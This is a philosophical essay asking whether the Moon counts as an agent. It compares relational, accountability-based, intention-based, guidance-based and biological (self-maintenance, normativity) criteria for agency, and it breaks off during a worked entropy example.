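Alvarez and Hyman define an agent by its powers. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* (Soltanzadeh, 2024) describes several writers who define it by its relations to other things. For Bruno Latour, an agent is anything that makes some difference to a state of affairs. This is close to the bare definition, but it requires an actual difference, not just the capacity to make one. The Moon easily meets Latour's definition. Karen Barad describes agency as "intervening in the world's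 becoming" and holds that it belongs to relationships, not to the things in them. On this view, the agency in the tide belongs to the interaction between the Moon and the sea.

Jane Bennett also focuses on groups rather than single things. In *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause quotes Bennett's claim that the power behind any effect is always a collectivity. Bennett calls this collectivity an assemblage, which can include people, tools and lifeless matter.

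Bennett's idea fits real tides rather well, because the Moon is only part of the explanation. The shape of a basin can make tides many times higher than the Moon's pull alone would.

It is hard to know where an assemblage ends. Soltanzadeh considers a military operator using a radar system. If only the operator and radar together are an agent, then the same reasoning applies to their unit, and then to the whole army and its allies, with each larger combination replacing the smaller one as the agent. For the tide, we would have to add the sea floor, the coast, the Sun and eventually the rest of the solar system. Soltanzadeh's solution is to allow agency at several levels at once, so that the radar, the operator with the radar, and the unit can all be agents. The Moon could then be an agent, and so could the Moon and the Earth together.

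Barad and Bennett belong to a movement called new materialism, which rejects the idea that matter is inert until a mind or an outside force sets it in motion. Hyman rejects that idea too, and traces its influence on theories of action to the 17th century. But he treats individual things as agents, while Barad and Bennett attribute agency to relationships and collectives.

New materialists also disagree with theorists of the organism, such as Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, who require an agent to behave in a goal-directed way, as bacteria can but the Moon apparently can't. These theorists can object that if the soil, a chair and the Moon are all agents, the word "agent" is no longer useful, because it doesn't distinguish a bacterium swimming towards sugar from a grain of sand drifting in the same water.

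New materialists can answer that focusing on living agents makes people overlook what other things contribute to history. Krause cites the ecologist Aldo Leopold. Historians debated how pioneers, traders and Native Americans influenced the settling of the American South and Midwest, but Leopold pointed out that the land mattered too. When settlers brought cows, ploughs, fire and axes to the cane-lands, bluegrass grew there.

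Leopold's example shows that a good history has to mention the soil, but not that the soil is an agent, since calling it a cause would correct the historians' mistake just as well. Theorists of the organism can also accept that lifeless things have important effects. They and the new materialists largely want to use the word "agent" for different purposes. They really disagree only if a new materialist also claims that there is no important difference between what a bacterium does and what a grain of sand does.

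### An agent only if it affects us

Soltanzadeh thinks it is unhelpful to count everything that has an effect as an agent. If a small asteroid hits a planet outside the Milky Way, he says, we gain nothing by calling the asteroid an agent. He excludes it because the collision plays no part in the life of anyone who attributes agency, which in practice means human beings, whereas other philosophers would exclude it because it lacks a mind or some other internal feature.

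On one account, an agent is something whose impact people experience and which influences what they do. Its inner workings don't matter. A die is an agent when someone throws it to decide what to wear. An ultrasound scanner is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when another doctor ignores the same images and trusts her own judgement. An alien hermit who spends a lifetime thinking about the meaning of existence isn't an agent, however intelligent.

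The Moon counts as an agent by this standard because it influences human decisions through the tides, which determine when ships can enter shallow harbours and when people can gather shellfish. It does this through what Soltanzadeh calls the channel of action, and he says action in this broad sense doesn't require mental states. He also allows for degrees of agency, so the Moon would presumably have more of it for a harbour pilot than for a farmer living far from the sea.

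Before there were people, however, the Moon wouldn't have been an agent. It was closer to the Earth in the distant past and raised stronger tides, but there was nobody for them to affect. It would have become an agent when people appeared, without any change in the Moon itself, and would stop being one if people died out. Under the bare definition, the Moon has been an agent throughout its history because it has always had the capacity to raise tides.

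Some ordinary words already work the way Soltanzadeh wants "agent" to work. People readily accept that a hill becomes a landmark when travellers start to steer by it, even though the hill itself stays the same. Soltanzadeh also says he is designing a concept for governing technology, not looking for a universal truth about agency. A regulator who wants to know which devices influence a hospital's decisions has no reason to care about remote asteroids or the tides of the distant past.

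But this result is hard to accept as an answer to whether the Moon is an agent. The Moon raised ancient tides in the same way as it raises today's, so a definition that treats them differently is mostly about people. It is even harder to accept that an alien who spent her life designing dams and diverting rivers would be no more of an agent than the hermit if no human ever felt the effects.

Soltanzadeh also says two things about agency that are in tension. He says that an agent is an agent because people perceive it as one, but also that it must really play a role in their activities, so nobody can grant or withdraw agency on a whim. Galileo, for example, denied that the Moon caused the tides, even though the tides affected sailors of his time whatever he believed. The Moon was therefore an agent for Galileo if the test is influence, but not if it is perception. Influence is the better test,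 because otherwise Galileo's mistake about the tides would have been enough to stop the Moon from being an agent for him.

### Hurricane Katrina and accountability

Krause excludes lifeless things for a different reason. She writes that Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane ethically or politically accountable. People hold only agents accountable, and she describes agents as sources of activity that can respond to ideas about what ought to be, such as principles of justice or the claims of other people. Neither the hurricane nor the Moon can do this. Weissman also ties agency to credit and blame.

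Krause thinks people can exercise agency without intending what they do. Oedipus didn't mean to kill his father but still regards the killing as his own deed. A woman who grips her handbag more tightly when a young black man approaches may contribute to racism without intending to. Krause thinks limiting agency to what people intend and control makes it too easy for them to disown their part in problems such as discrimination and climate change.

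She also thinks matter plays a large part in human agency. Nobody would hear her speak if the air didn't carry the sound, and at breakfast her chair holds her up while gravity holds her down. What people can do depends on how other people and physical things respond to what they start. By this reasoning, the Moon contributes to a pilot's agency when the pilot brings a ship into harbour on a rising tide. But it can contribute without being an agent, just as the hurricane can cause misery without being one.

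A defender of the broad sense of agency can answer Krause by separating what caused the damage from who is responsible for it. The defender can draw on Hyman, who argues that the distinction between active and passive cuts across the distinction between voluntary and not voluntary. When Hyman unknowingly treads on an ant in his garden, he kills it, but not voluntarily. A patient who agrees to an operation undergoes it voluntarily, although the surgeon is the one who acts. So being the agent of a change doesn't settle whether someone is to blame for it.

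According to Buckareff's review, Hyman treats voluntariness as an ethical concept: roughly, a person does something voluntarily when she does it neither out of ignorance nor under compulsion. Taken literally, this might mean that the Moon raises the tide voluntarily, since the Moon is not the sort of thing that can be ignorant. The definition therefore makes sense only for things that can know and choose. With that restriction, Hyman can say that a hurricane that destroys houses is the agent of their destruction and that it makes no sense to blame it.

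This answers Krause's argument. Both views imply that nobody will blame the hurricane, so her example can't show which of them is right about agency. It does show why a political theorist might prefer the narrower word. She needs a word that distinguishes people and institutions that can change what they do when others hold them to account from things that can't, such as the weather.

Soltanzadeh raises a related practical concern about views that only combinations of people and machines have agency. The law has to hold particular people liable for wrongdoing, and it can't do this if no individual in the combination is an agent. The same concern applies to floods. If a council builds a sea wall too low and a spring tide comes over it, the Moon has helped to raise the water, but only the council can explain its decision, pay for the damage and build a higher wall. Calling the Moon an agent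 does no harm here unless someone uses that to excuse the council.

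## Philosophical arguments that agency requires intention, guidance or consciousness

In *Active Power in General*, the first of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid treats the ability to have acted otherwise as the mark of an agent. A council that built its sea wall too low could have built a higher one, but the Moon couldn't have pulled less hard on the sea. Reid thought only beings with a will can really act, which excludes the Moon.

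### Reid on active power

Reid agreed with Locke that our only clear idea of active power comes from our own willing. When we watch a plant grow, we see the growth but not what produces it, but when we decide to move an arm, we are conscious of exerting ourselves. Without that experience, Reid says, we would probably have no idea of active power, just as nobody would have had the idea of seeing if everyone had been blind.

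Reid adds that "power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it" (quoted in Alvarez, 2010, *Thomas Reid*). A thing that can't help producing an effect is subject to necessity and has no power over it. If a thing can either produce the effect or not, something must determine which, and Reid could conceive of nothing but a will that would do this. A will needs some understanding, because nobody can will something without some conception of it. He concluded that active power most probably belongs only to beings with both will and understanding.

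Reid's view implies that the Moon has no active power, because it can't withhold its pull. He knew that this sounds odd to people who have heard that gravity keeps the Moon in its orbit. He replied that gravity is a law, and a law describes how things happen without making them happen, just as the rules of navigation never steered a ship. He also imagined three people watching a magnet turn a compass needle. A sailor thinks the magnet moves it, a follower of Descartes thinks a stream of fine particles pushes it, and a follower of Newton admits that he doesn't know the cause and looks only for the law. All three speak of the magnet's power to attract, but Reid thought the Newtonian knew the most, because he recognised that he didn't know the cause.

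Reid allowed that we can speak of the powers of matter in a "lax" sense, and in that sense the Moon has the power to raise tides. But he thought the real agent of the tide must be out of sight, either God or something working under God.

Reid's argument depends on the assumption that matter is completely inert, which Alvarez calls dubious and says people mistook for a scientific result. Without that assumption, we don't need a hidden agent to explain the tide. Reid also assumes that we can conceive of power only on the model of our own will. Even if he is right, that is only a fact about our ideas. If all people were blind, they might have no idea of seeing, but the birds around them could still see.

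Reid's claim that a power to act implies a power not to act would exclude the Moon even if matter were active. But he gives little support for it except that the alternative is hard to conceive. He would have to say that Alvarez and Hyman's acid dissolves zinc only by necessity, and they could reasonably ask why that can't be a power too.

Reid also applies his standard strictly to people. He says, plausibly, that we don't digest our food or circulate our blood by our own power, since these don't depend on our will. But he also admits that nobody knows what happens between a decision to raise an arm and the arm's rising. Other agents might cause the movement, in which case the person isn't strictly its cause. Reid thought this made no moral difference, since a man who deliberately shoots his neighbour is guilty of murder even though he gave the bullet none of its speed.

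Alvarez objects that a theory of how people change the physical world shouldn't leave open whether they change it. She also finds a regress in Reid's account. If every use of active power requires an act of will, and people cause their acts of will by using active power, then each act of will requires an earlier one. She suggests dropping the claim that matter is inert, along with the separate acts of will, and saying that people have the power to move their bodies directly. This keeps a version of Reid's account of agents but gives up much of his argument that the Moon isn't one.

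Reid's standard also excludes a lot of animal behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he classed instinct as a "mechanical" principle that involves no thought or intention, and attributed honeycombs and spiders' webs to instinct. An animal with a will would still lack active power if it had no control over what it willed.

### Davidson and the spilled coffee

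Donald Davidson proposed a less demanding criterion in his 1971 essay *Agency*. A person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description. He illustrates this with spilled coffee. A woman who tips out her cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee, spills the coffee intentionally, so she is the agent. If she believes that the cup holds tea, she doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but she is still the agent. This is because she empties the cup intentionally, and Davidson regards emptying the cup and spilling the coffee as one event with two descriptions. If the coffee spills because someone jogs her hand, she is not the agent, since nothing she did was intentional under any description.

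Davidson's criterion deals with mistakes better than Reid's. Reid held that we can't truthfully attribute to someone what she did without knowledge or intention. Taken strictly, this implies that the woman who thought her coffee was tea didn't spill the coffee, though we would naturally say she spilled it by mistake.

We can describe what the Moon does in endless ways, saying for example that it raises the sea, slows the Earth's rotation or floats a boat off a mudbank. On Davidson's early view, acting intentionally means acting for a reason, and having a reason means having a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The Moon has neither, so it does nothing intentionally under any of these descriptions. If a smuggler times his landing for high water, the intention is his, and what he does intentionally is land the cargo.

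Davidson thought that the way we describe effects also sets agents apart. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window, we can say that Jones broke the window. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an action to include its effects. We don't say that the bat broke the window, and Davidson took our saying that the ball broke it to be short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

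The Moon seems more like the bat. If the tide lifts a boat that then damages a pier, it would be strange to say the Moon damaged the pier. But the accordion effect isn't a very reliable test. When a storm blows down a tree that crushes a car, people readily say the storm wrecked the car, without thinking the storm meant to.

What Davidson's criterion excludes depends on what can have beliefs and desires. He later argued that having them requires language, which would exclude cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to an animal whenever they best explain its behaviour. Even on that view, it can be hard to tell whether a cat has a desire for food, which represents what it wants, or only a drive, which needn't represent anything.

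Decisions are also a problem for the criterion, because nobody intends to decide to take the bus before deciding to take it. Alfred Mele answers that a person making up her mind usually intends to settle what to do, so her decision is intentional under the description "making a decision", even if not under "deciding to take the bus".

Hornsby (2004) points out in *Agency and Actions* that people can also do things intentionally without moving. For example, someone who doesn't want to be disturbed may let the telephone ring, but no event counts as her letting it ring. Similarly, a woman who wants revenge on a producer could spoil his show by drugging the leading performer or by simply not turning up, and her wish for revenge would explain either equally well. Davidson opens his essay by asking which *events* in a person's life reveal agency, which leaves out cases like these, where a person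 exercises agency without producing an event. The Moon produces many events but does nothing intentionally.

### Why an intention isn't enough

Davidson's work also led to the standard theory of action. On this theory, a person acts intentionally when her mental states cause her movement and make sense of it from her point of view. For example, her desire to be warm and her belief that shutting the window will help together cause her to reach for it.

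An intention can cause exactly what the person intended without the person doing it intentionally. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man means to kill his uncle for an inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention caused the death by leading him to make the drive, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally.

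Davidson's own example is more troubling for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to get rid of the weight and danger. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the man falls. The nephew was at least driving, but the loosening of the climber's grip wasn't an action at all.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. They show that the intention has to cause the movement in the right way, and it is difficult to explain what "the right way" means without relying on the idea of control, which the theory was supposed to explain. Davidson doubted that anyone could do it, and Alvin Goldman thought it was a job for science. Others have suggested that the movement must be sensitive to the details of the intention. If the climber were letting go on purpose, planning to open his left hand first would change how he moved, but the plan would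 make no such difference if his nerves loosened his grip.

On the standard theory, a mind alone wouldn't make the Moon an agent. Even if the Moon wanted to raise the sea, the sea would still rise because of the Moon's mass, not because of that desire.

Hornsby thinks an account of action that mentions only events and states has a deeper problem than deviant chains, because it leaves out the person. When we ask why someone offered a friend an aspirin, we want to learn something about the person who offered it, not why an event of aspirin-offering took place. Mele replies to objections of this kind that the person isn't left out, since the human being who has the desires, not the desires themselves, deliberates and decides.

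### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt objected to causal theories because they distinguish an action from a mere movement by what happened beforehand. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that the difference lies in what happens during the movement, and that a movement is an action only if the agent is guiding it. The climber isn't guiding his hands as they slacken, so he isn't acting, whatever caused them to slacken.

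Guidance doesn't require constant interference. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. She is happy with its speed and direction, so she does nothing. The car is still moving under her guidance because she is ready and able to brake or steer if necessary.

Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by an agent from purposive movement more generally. In his sense, movement is purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise disturb its course, and when whatever explains the disturbance doesn't also explain the adjustments. The dilation of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but a mechanism inside her guides it, so she doesn't dilate them herself.

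When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its own legs. Frankfurt asks us to imagine that a boy has tied strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern. The movements then only happen to the spider. This is one of his best examples because the contrast is obvious even to someone who doubts that spiders have intentions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several defenders of the causal theory have since argued that it can explain guidance too. The obvious way is to say that an intention steers a movement as well as starting it. That may work for people, but it doesn't help with the spider unless the spider has something like an intention.

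Frankfurt clearly didn't think that guidance requires reflection or a human kind of mind. But he doesn't make clear why leg movements belong to the spider when the pupil's movements don't belong to the person. Nerves control both, and both adjust to changing conditions. One possible answer, which would make the distinction a matter of degree, is that walking draws on the animal's senses and limbs together, much as Hyman suggested for web-spinning, while the pupil reflex is a fairly isolated process.

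O'Brien asks for more than this, though she is defining intentional agency rather than agency in general. She imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps flying towards it, no matter how much evidence there is of a barrier it can't pass. She suggests that an intentional agent should be able to revise its information, let go of a desire it can't satisfy, and have some independence from the desires its biology or designer gave it.

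Independence alone isn't enough for agency. O'Brien describes a computer with a built-in motivating state that, in certain circumstances, has an 80 percent chance of being inactive and a 20 percent chance of producing behaviour. The designer hasn't determined what the computer will do on a given occasion, but it still isn't clear that the computer itself controls what it does. A cat that stops stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog seems a better candidate, even if the cat can't think of the dog as a reason to stop.

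Nothing guides the Moon's orbit in Frankfurt's sense. If an asteroid knocked the Moon into a slightly wider orbit, nothing would bring the Moon back to the old one.

The Moon's rotation is less straightforward, because the Earth's pull corrects it when an impact disturbs it. Whether this correction is purposive depends on how we read the second part of Frankfurt's definition. The impact explains why the Moon is out of line, and being out of line, together with the Earth's gravity, explains why it swings back. We could treat this as a single explanation, in which case the correction isn't purposive, or we could count gravity as a separate mechanism, like the pupil reflex. But even on the second reading, the Moon isn't guiding itself. The Earth's gravity does most of the correcting, so the Moon is in roughly the same position as the spider on strings.

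### Steward on settling what happens

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward develops a modern version of Reid's idea that an agent could have done otherwise. She holds that an agent settles things that were open until then. For example, a woman at a bus stop settles whether she will scratch her ear in the next second by doing it or not doing it. Steward extends this to many other animals, such as a dog that settles which way round a tree it will run.

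She argues from this that determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, must be false. If it were true, they would have fixed the dog's route long before the dog was born, leaving the dog nothing to settle, but she holds that animals do settle things.

On this view, the Moon settles nothing, because nothing about its pull is left for it to determine. Openness isn't enough either. The timing of a radioactive atom's decay may be open until it happens, but the atom doesn't settle it. Steward also requires an agent to have a body it can move, some kind of point of view, and at least simple mental states such as wanting and perceiving.

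Compatibilists, who think agency can exist even if determinism is true, reply that settling something doesn't require it to have been open in Steward's sense. A judge settles a case even if a clerk who knows her well could have predicted the ruling. If determinism is true, earlier events fixed the ruling, but they did so through the judge's reading of the evidence, and if she had judged differently, the ruling would have been different. Steward would answer that earlier events had already settled the case and the judge only passed on the result.

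Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free when they can do what they will. Reid objected that this view is contradictory because it puts the action in a person's power but not the willing that the action depends on.

The compatibilists have the stronger position, at least on agency. If physicists established that determinism is true, few people would conclude that dogs had never run round trees. But compatibilists can't say only that an agent settles whatever depends on it, because the height of the tide depends on the Moon. They have to say that the outcome depends on what the agent wants, notices or decides. This reference to a mind excludes the Moon from their account, not a requirement that the outcome be undetermined.

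### Does agency require consciousness?

Consciousness isn't enough for purposive agency. A surgical patient whose anaesthetic fails may feel everything while another drug keeps her from moving to carry out any of her purposes. If the Moon could feel its rock flexing every month, it would raise the tides just as before, and the feeling wouldn't give it a goal. It is much harder to say whether consciousness is necessary.

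Reid's account suggests that agency requires consciousness, since he thought we know active power only through awareness of our own effort. But how we learn about something doesn't show what it must be like in every case. Steward's requirement of a point of view suggests a better argument. For something to be up to a creature, there arguably has to be somebody for it to be up to, and without experience there would be only mechanisms like the one that controls the pupil. This would explain why Frankfurt's spider is an agent, if spiders have experiences. However, nobody knows whether they do, and we don't hesitate to say that the spider walks.

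People also do many things without consciously thinking about them. Davidson thought a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste could be acting intentionally without being aware of the relevant belief and desire, as long as he would have reasoned from them had he been aware of them. In a 2001 study, John Bargh and his colleagues reported that cues could lead people to pursue a goal, such as doing a task accurately, without realising it. Some well-known experiments of this type have failed to replicate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Davidson's cook and Bargh's participants are awake, so while these examples show that a conscious creature can have an unconscious goal, they don't settle whether a creature without any experience can be an agent.

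Sleepwalking looks like a more direct test. In 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 20 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and badly injured her father. His defence was that he had been asleep throughout, and the jury acquitted him. Driving that far requires steering round bends and stopping in the right place, so something was guiding the car. If Parks himself was guiding it, agency doesn't require ordinary waking awareness, but if only a mechanism inside him was, the drive resembles the movement of the pupil on a much larger scale.

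We can't tell which from the acquittal, because a court decides whether someone is responsible, not whether he is an agent in Frankfurt's sense. Some sleepwalkers also remember dreamlike experiences, so we can't assume that sleepwalkers experience nothing. Intuitions about sleepwalkers also vary in milder cases. Hyman and Buckareff, for example, disagree about whether murmuring in one's sleep is an action.

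Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s raised doubts about whether conscious intentions start our movements at all. He asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge. A brain signal began about 350 milliseconds before the time at which they reported feeling it, and Libet inferred that the movement didn't begin consciously. A later model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues attributes the timing of the movement to random fluctuations in brain activity that cross a threshold. These fluctuations matter most when a person has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, which isn't the case for most decisions. But if Libet were right, anyone who thinks a conscious intention must start every action would have to conclude that people rarely act, and most of us would rather give up that requirement.

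The same question is more pressing for artificial systems, which can behave purposefully even though it is very doubtful that they feel anything. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that basic agency doesn't require consciousness. They define it as a capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and think bacteria have it without being aware of anything. They leave open the possibility that future machines could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

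Formosa and colleagues also argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency because designers and training data fix their objectives in advance, not because they are unconscious. This argument has at least two weak points. Evolution also fixed the bacterium's goals in advance, so Formosa and colleagues need to explain why getting goals from design and training counts against agency when getting them from evolution doesn't. They also describe language models as simply reacting to prompts, which fits a chatbot answering a question better than a system that works through a long task and changes its approach when something fails.

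*Agency as a functional kind* uses the modelling of outcomes as its test for agency, and the test is meant to include both natural and artificial agents. This is also a proposal about how to define agency. Neither paper shows that experience is irrelevant to agency, but both show that a definition can separate agents from non-agents in many cases without mentioning experience.

### What these cases can establish

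Most of the arguments in this debate rest on pairs of cases that involve much the same movement. A woman tips out her coffee, or spills it because someone jogs her hand. A climber lets go of a rope, or loses his grip because of nerves. A spider walks, or a boy moves its legs by pulling strings tied to them. Comparing such cases is a good way to find out what we mean when we say that a creature did something, rather than that something happened to it. Almost everyone gives the same verdict on these pairs, and getting them wrong would be a serious problem for a theory of intentional or guided action.

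But each pair compares a creature with itself in different circumstances, not with an acid or a moon. The rules of race-walking distinguish walking from running quite precisely without showing that runners don't move. Similarly, the coffee and rope cases can show what intentional action requires without showing that nothing else is action.

Frankfurt's contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to it doesn't fit the tide very well. The Moon doesn't guide the tide, so the tide isn't something the Moon does in his sense, but the tide happens to the sea, not to the Moon. His contrast is useful for creatures that can be active or passive in their own movements, and he didn't mean it to distinguish causes from effects. Defenders of the standard theory can accept this and treat intentional agency as one kind among several.

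Reid, Davidson and Frankfurt also stop agreeing once the example is not a person. Reid would attribute a spider's web to instinct, and Davidson would deny that the spider has beliefs or desires, but Frankfurt calls it an agent. If our intuitions tracked a single concept of agency, it would be odd for them to disagree about something as ordinary as a spider, so they probably wanted the concept for different purposes. Reid cared about what people can be held responsible for, and a spider can't be held responsible for anything. Frankfurt wanted to know the difference between moving and being moved, and a spider walking over gravel illustrates that difference as clearly as any person does.

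## Criteria from biology: self-maintenance, control and norms

A bacterium swimming towards sugar has no intentions and probably no experiences, so philosophers who require either would put it in the same class as the Moon. Many biologists would not. The bacterium needs the sugar, and it seems to be doing something about it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to say what this amounts to without mentioning minds. They start from a deliberately uncontroversial description, on which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from it:

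- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings and doesn't need an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system, not its environment, is the source of the activity between them.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by a norm, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

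### The three conditions in a bacterium

*E. coli* swims in straight runs and tumbles between them, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. Receptors in its membrane detect sugar, and the cell responds to whether the concentration has risen or fallen. If it has risen, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. The cell has no map and, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, can rely only on a single quantity that goes up or down.

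The bacterium meets the individuality condition because its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. More exactly, Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going. Any process cut off from the network would run down. A pen, a lamp and a table form a "workplace" only because somebody works there. If every agent needed an observer to make it an individual, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

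Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. The source of an activity can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still doing something. It is also hard to define the source by looking for changes in the system that regularly come before changes in its surroundings, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the world in almost the same way, except for a split second at the top.

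Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects how the other changes:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

So far neither side is special. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. An agent can sometimes change one of these conditions, p, through its own state:

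Δp = H(S)

The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing to falling, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The bacterium changes how often it tumbles, which affects which water it meets next. This version of the condition is easier for the Moon to meet than the energy version, because it allows the Earth's rotation to power the tide. It requires only that the Moon at some point change the conditions under which it and the Earth interact.

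The definition also needs the norm, because a person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't directed at anything. A kitten keeping warm against its mother needs the warmth, but the mother regulates it. The bacterium has a need and regulates how it is met. It can also make mistakes. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food.

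### The Moon, a flame, a hurricane and a droplet

Barandiaran and colleagues don't say whether flames or hurricanes are agents, and they mention self-propelled droplets only in passing. The table applies their definition to these cases.

| Case | Individuality | Source of activity | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | fails | fails | fails |
| Candle flame | probably passes | probably fails | disputed |
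| Hurricane | probably passes | disputed | disputed |
| Oil droplet | probably fails | disputed | disputed |
| Bacterium | passes | passes | passes |

Gravity holds the Moon together, but its parts don't maintain one another. The Apollo astronauts brought 382 kilograms of it back to Earth, and that rock has lasted more than fifty years without the rest of the Moon. The Moon also does nothing to change how it interacts with the Earth. Its pull on the sea depends on its mass, which stays the same, and on its distance, which the Earth's tidal bulges are slowly increasing. Nor is there any standard the Moon could fail to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature, and the same is true of moons.

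A candle flame comes closer to meeting these criteria. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour makes more heat, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame seems to pass the test for individuality. But it doesn't adjust what it does when the wax or the air runs short. One exception is that a braided wick curls over as it burns, so the flame burns off the tip and stays roughly the same size. On a generous reading this could be called regulation, though it is mostly due to the candle-maker's choice of wick.

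A hurricane is harder to exclude. Its winds speed up evaporation from the sea, which feeds the storm. Taken literally, the written definition requires only that a system change its interaction with its environment in a way that helps maintain the system, so the hurricane meets it. However, the same winds churn up cold water from below, which weakens the storm. The hurricane does both things whether or not they help, whereas the bacterium changes its behaviour when conditions worsen.

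In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described oil droplets that swim. The oil contains a compound that reacts with the surrounding alkaline water to form a soap-like substance. The reaction sets up a flow inside the droplet, which carries more of the compound to the surface and keeps the droplet moving. In a chemical gradient it moves in a consistent direction, much as a bacterium does. But the droplet would hold together without the reaction, because oil and water don't mix, and swimming only uses up its fuel. The droplet therefore doesn't meet the criterion of self-maintenance. The loop of reaction and flow does meet it if we treat that loop as the system, because it sustains itself for a while and moving into fresh water probably helps it continue.

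Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes a stricter version of the theory that excludes both flames and hurricanes. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio require "closure of constraints", a network of parts that channel matter and energy and together produce and maintain one another. Some of these parts must also have the function of managing the system's interactions with its environment, as the bacterium's flagellum does. Flames and hurricanes have no such parts.

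### Can self-maintenance give rise to norms?

A bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing itself. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that norms come from this need for constant self-maintenance. Some events help the bacterium to continue and others threaten it, so they are good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. They take the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that a living thing has to keep doing something to go on existing.

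The Moon continues to exist without doing anything to maintain itself. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) contrasts a rock, which lasts because it is hard and chemically inert, with an organism, which constantly replaces its atoms and preserves only the pattern they form. If an asteroid destroyed the Moon, the Moon would not have failed at anything.

One objection is that needing something in order to exist doesn't create a standard. An ice cube needs the cold, but it isn't doing badly when it melts. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that norms arise only where a thing's existence depends on its own activity, and the ice cube does nothing to stay frozen. But a flame does keep itself going, so this answer doesn't rule out norms for flames. Barandiaran and colleagues count the kitten's warmth as meeting a norm even though its mother regulates it, so it is hard to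 see why a draught shouldn't be bad for the flame. They could accept that a flame has norms but deny that it is an agent, because it doesn't regulate anything by those norms.

Fulda's more technical objection is that being causally necessary for survival is the wrong kind of relation to explain purpose. If a cheetah turns left in order to catch a gazelle, its goal calls for that turn in those circumstances and would call for a different turn in others. If the gazelle had gone right, the cheetah would have gone right too. But knowing that an activity causes a system to survive doesn't tell us what the system would have done in other circumstances. A system with several ways of getting food may not even need the one it used.

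He also thinks the theory picks out the wrong goals. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it usually won't die. Self-maintenance seems to make success and failure a matter of existing or not existing, but a sick animal can live badly for years.

Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this second complaint, because they allow norms to be a matter of degree and don't require every failure to threaten the system's existence directly. Missing one insect can matter because an animal that always missed would starve. Goals that work against survival are harder to explain. A Pacific salmon that stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies is succeeding at something other than maintaining itself.

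Potter and Mitchell can account for the salmon because they base norms on natural selection. Sugar means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors did better when they swam towards it, and what counts is the survival and reproduction of the whole organism, not of its parts. But this account has trouble with a different case, an exact copy of *E. coli* that a chemist assembled from scratch. The copy would swim towards sugar just as the original does, but it would have no ancestors. Anyone who thinks that the copy could also fail to find food has a reason to prefer self-maintenance as the source of norms, at least for simple cells.

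The word "norm" is perhaps too strong in both theories. Self-maintenance clearly gives a bacterium needs, and whether it meets them is a matter of fact. That doesn't show that the bacterium *ought* to do anything in the way a person ought to keep a promise. But having needs still separates the bacterium from the Moon, since nothing the Moon does meets a need of its own.

### The scrambling test

A bacterium's survival depends on its movements matching where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure this kind of dependence. They break the correlation between a system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and ask whether the system is less able to go on existing. Information that helps it do so counts as semantic, or meaningful. Carlo Rovelli has explored similar ideas.

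They measure how well a system is surviving by its entropy, because a living thing can be in only a tiny fraction of the states its atoms could form. Let S be the entropy of the system at the end of some chosen period. The value of the information is then:

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

A made-up case shows how this works. An animal has food on its left or its right, with equal probability, and knows which. It always finds the food and ends up alive, which for simplicity is a single state with an entropy of zero. Now scramble what it knows, so that it goes the wrong way half the time and dies. If there are 1,024 equally likely ways of being dead, the final entropy is:

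½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2,048 = 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 bits

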